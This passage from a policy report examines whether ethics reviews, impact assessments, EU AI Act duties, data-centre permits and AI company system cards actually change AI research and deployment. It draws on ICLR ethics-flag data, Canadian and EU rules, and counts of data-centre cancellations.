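A better test comes from ICLR, another major conference, which publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. Reviewers there can tick a box to flag an ethical concern. For *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) searched 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 with a flag. The conference had rejected 1,857 of these or the authors had withdrawn them. The researchers found later public versions of 446 and compared each one with the original:

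| What changed in relation to the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The substantive changes included removing details that identified people, obtaining consent and restricting access to data. Nishi and colleagues read 25 cases more closely and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. One author they interviewed described peer review as "really about an editorial process".

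The figure of 83% without a substantive change probably understates the effect of ethics flags. It leaves out flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors had the strongest reason to satisfy reviewers, and projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag. Some flags were also mistaken or unnecessary. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers raised the concern, and in 6 of the 25 cases the authors had already been following the practice in question. However, some of the 17% may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons.

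Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper, so that new reviewers can follow them up. They also suggest an ethics check before researchers collect data.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Since 2019, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using a system that makes or helps make administrative decisions. The department fills in this questionnaire itself, and its answers place the system at one of four levels. Higher levels require stronger safeguards, and at the top two, a person must make the final decision. Since 2023, departments have also had to publish the assessment and the findings of any required peer review before launch, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

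The assessment has some force because its result determines what the department must do. But the department scores its own project, so it has a reason to choose answers that put the system at a lower level. Outsiders can challenge those answers if the department publishes the assessment on time.

Compliance has been so slow that the government gave existing systems until 24 June 2026, seven years after the directive took effect, according to *SCITUS* (2026). *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examines what Canada's public register of federal AI systems leaves out. A register can help outsiders find systems that lack an assessment, but a published assessment doesn't show whether officials changed anything because of it. Comparing project plans from before and after an assessment could show this, but none of these studies did so.

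The assessment also focuses on the effects of government decisions. A department that uses a commercial language model to sort benefit claims is required to consider the claimants but not the people who labelled the model's training data.

### International guides

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, published an Ethical Impact Assessment in 2023 to help governments apply its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Public bodies can use it before they sign a contract for an AI system. It covers many subjects, including the environment. A large public buyer could use it to demand energy figures or better terms for data workers, because suppliers want the contract. But UNESCO can't block a purchase or penalise a government that skips the assessment.

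ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025 by two international standards bodies, gives organisations guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society. It covers when to do an assessment, whom to involve and how to record the results. It sets no requirements, so an organisation can follow it carefully and still go ahead with a harmful project. The standard could improve a review that somebody else has the power to enforce, but it doesn't give anyone that power.

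### What the EU requires

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk AI system. These organisations include public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The organisation has to describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong and how people will supervise the system. It then sends the results to a regulator, but doesn't need the regulator's approval. A July 2026 amendment lets organisations reuse parts of their data-protection assessments (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

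EU lawmakers have postponed this duty, among others, to 2 December 2027, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. If a type of high-risk system was on the market before the new date, suppliers can also keep selling it without meeting extra requirements, as long as they don't significantly change its design. Companies therefore have a reason to launch systems before the rules apply and to avoid redesigning them afterwards.

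Even then, the assessment won't cover most of the costs described in this report. It concerns people affected by the system "in the specific context" in which an organisation uses it, while a Kenyan annotator or a town next to a data centre is affected by how the model was made or powered. Many everyday uses of chatbots also fall outside the high-risk categories.

#### Energy figures that the public can't see

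Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to record each model's known or estimated energy consumption. Open models are exempt from this requirement unless they pose what the law calls a systemic risk. The Act's duty to summarise training content has applied to new models since the same date.

Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice can use a standard form, reproduced in IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form*. On it, they report training energy in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures. A developer who lacks essential information from its computing supplier can enter "N/A" and explain what is missing. The form also covers how much computation a sample inference task takes and how the developer had its data annotated. It has no fields for the electricity used in inference, water use or annotators' pay.

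The regulator sees the completed form only if it asks, and must keep the contents confidential. Completing the form could still change behaviour, because a company that has to calculate a figure may notice waste. But customers can't use a confidential figure to choose a more efficient model, and researchers can't check it.

There is also no agreed way to measure the energy. The AI Act calls for standards on energy-efficient AI, but *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says they are not yet available, so the detailed documentation rules remain undefined. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Without standards, one developer could count only the final training runs while another counts the whole project. For Olmo 3, the second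 figure is more than six times the first.

Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the European Commission has consulted companies on how to measure AI's energy use and emissions, and is considering a label. A public label would reach buyers, as refrigerator labels do. It would work best for comparing models on the same task, since a model that does harder work may reasonably use more energy.

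### Data-centre permits can stop a project

Developers usually need permission from local government to build a data centre in the United States. Officials can refuse a permit, attach conditions or change the zoning rules that determine what people may build where. They often have no expertise in AI, but unlike most of the other reviewers described here, they can stop construction.

They have been using this power more often. In the third quarter of 2026, community opposition stopped 16 projects, up from 7 a year earlier, according to McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*. Local governments formally refused seven and blocked four through zoning bans, and the developers withdrew the other five. The count comes from a firm called Relae. Other organisations' totals are hard to compare because they count different outcomes:

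| Source | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | To early October | Cancelled | Not given here | Over $260 billion |

The first row comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), the second from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) and the last from Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). A delayed project may still go ahead, so the first two rows can't be added to the others. The dollar figures are sums developers had announced, and some developers might never have spent the money.

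Many governments have gone beyond reviewing single projects. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums (temporary bans) on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, and Maine's fell one House vote short. Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) reports that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. New York has introduced the first statewide moratorium on new very large ("hyperscale") data centres. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes officials using such pauses to write rules on land, water and electricity before a developer applies. This is a strong form of early review, because nobody has yet bought land or signed a contract.

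#### Does a refusal reduce harm or move it?

These counts don't include what developers did afterwards, so they can't show how many cancelled data centres moved to another site. That number probably depends on what is limiting construction. If developers are short of chips, refusing one site won't reduce the total, because the chips will go to another. If they are short of sites with enough power, a refusal may reduce how much they build, at least for a few years. Chips and grid connections are both scarce, so both effects are likely.

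Moving a data centre can make its emissions much better or worse. Using the UN University's figures for average grids, one that consumes 1 TWh a year would cause roughly:

- 346,000 tonnes of CO2e in the United States
- 637,000 tonnes in India
- 42,000 tonnes in France

The harm from water use and air pollution depends even more on the exact place. If a developer moves from a town with little spare water to a river basin with plenty, the town gains a lot and the world may gain too. But a developer who has lost one hearing may choose a place where residents are less organised, whether or not it has more water. The pollution would then affect people with less power to object.

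Local objections can also improve a project without moving it, as they did when Google switched to air cooling in Uruguay. A council could grant a permit on the condition that the developer limits water use on the hottest day or pays for new pipes. Counts of cancelled projects leave out such changes, which may prevent more harm than refusals do.

A refusal doesn't prove that reviewers found a serious harm, either. Residents may object to noise, the loss of farmland or AI in general, and officials facing an election may block a well-designed data centre. Permits also don't cover how the company obtained its training data or what it pays annotators overseas.

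### What AI companies assess before release

Leading AI companies publish a "system card" with many new models, describing the tests they ran before release. These tests concentrate on what the model could do or help someone do, such as making a biological weapon, breaking into computers or evading human control. The results can change how a model is released. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

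The labour, data, energy and water used to make the model get much less space. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 lists the kinds of training data and says that the company's web crawler respects robots.txt. It also says that Anthropic works only with data-work platforms that share its belief in fair pay, and that outside experts analyse the company's carbon footprint every year. It gives no figures for wages, energy or water. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, describes the training data in a few general categories and gives no energy or water figures.

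Developers can publish more, as Meta did in its 2024 model card for Llama 3.1. Meta estimated that training had emitted 11,390 tonnes of CO2e, based on the local electricity supply. The card didn't cover water use or data workers, and a figure published on release day comes too late to affect the training.

Companies can defend this focus because a model that helped someone cause an epidemic could do far more damage than its electricity use, and the staff who test for that danger know little about cooling towers or wages. But other staff could examine the other harms. The purchasing department, for example, could check a labelling supplier's contracts months before anyone tests the finished model.

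Current proposals for regulation would not close the gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. The proposal concerns dangerous capabilities, so a company could meet all its requirements without disclosing how much water it used or how it got its training data.

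### Which features go with changed decisions?

Review seems to change less when it comes late. The Stanford researcher who had already collected the data couldn't act on the panel's advice, and most of the ICLR authors who received an ethics flag on a finished paper did not change their methods. The reviewer's power to withhold something also seems to matter. Researchers made concessions while a grant or a reviewer's score depended on those concessions, and local governments were able to stop data centres because developers could not build without a permit.

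However, the evidence can't separate the effect of a scheme's power from the effect of acting early, because the schemes with the most power also tend to act early. Nor can it establish that either one causes the changes. Stanford's applicants may have been unusually willing to listen, and a developer that withdraws after a protest may also have lost its financing. Results are also hard to compare across schemes, because a revised research question, a deleted dataset and a cancelled building all count as changes but prevent very different amounts of harm.

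A funder could test early review by giving it to a random half of its grant applicants and having outsiders compare the projects a year later. If 10% of projects made a substantive ethical change without review and 25% did with it, the funder would need about 100 projects in each half to detect the difference reliably. At Stanford's first-year rate of 35 small grants, that would take nearly six years, so several funders would have to run the trial together.
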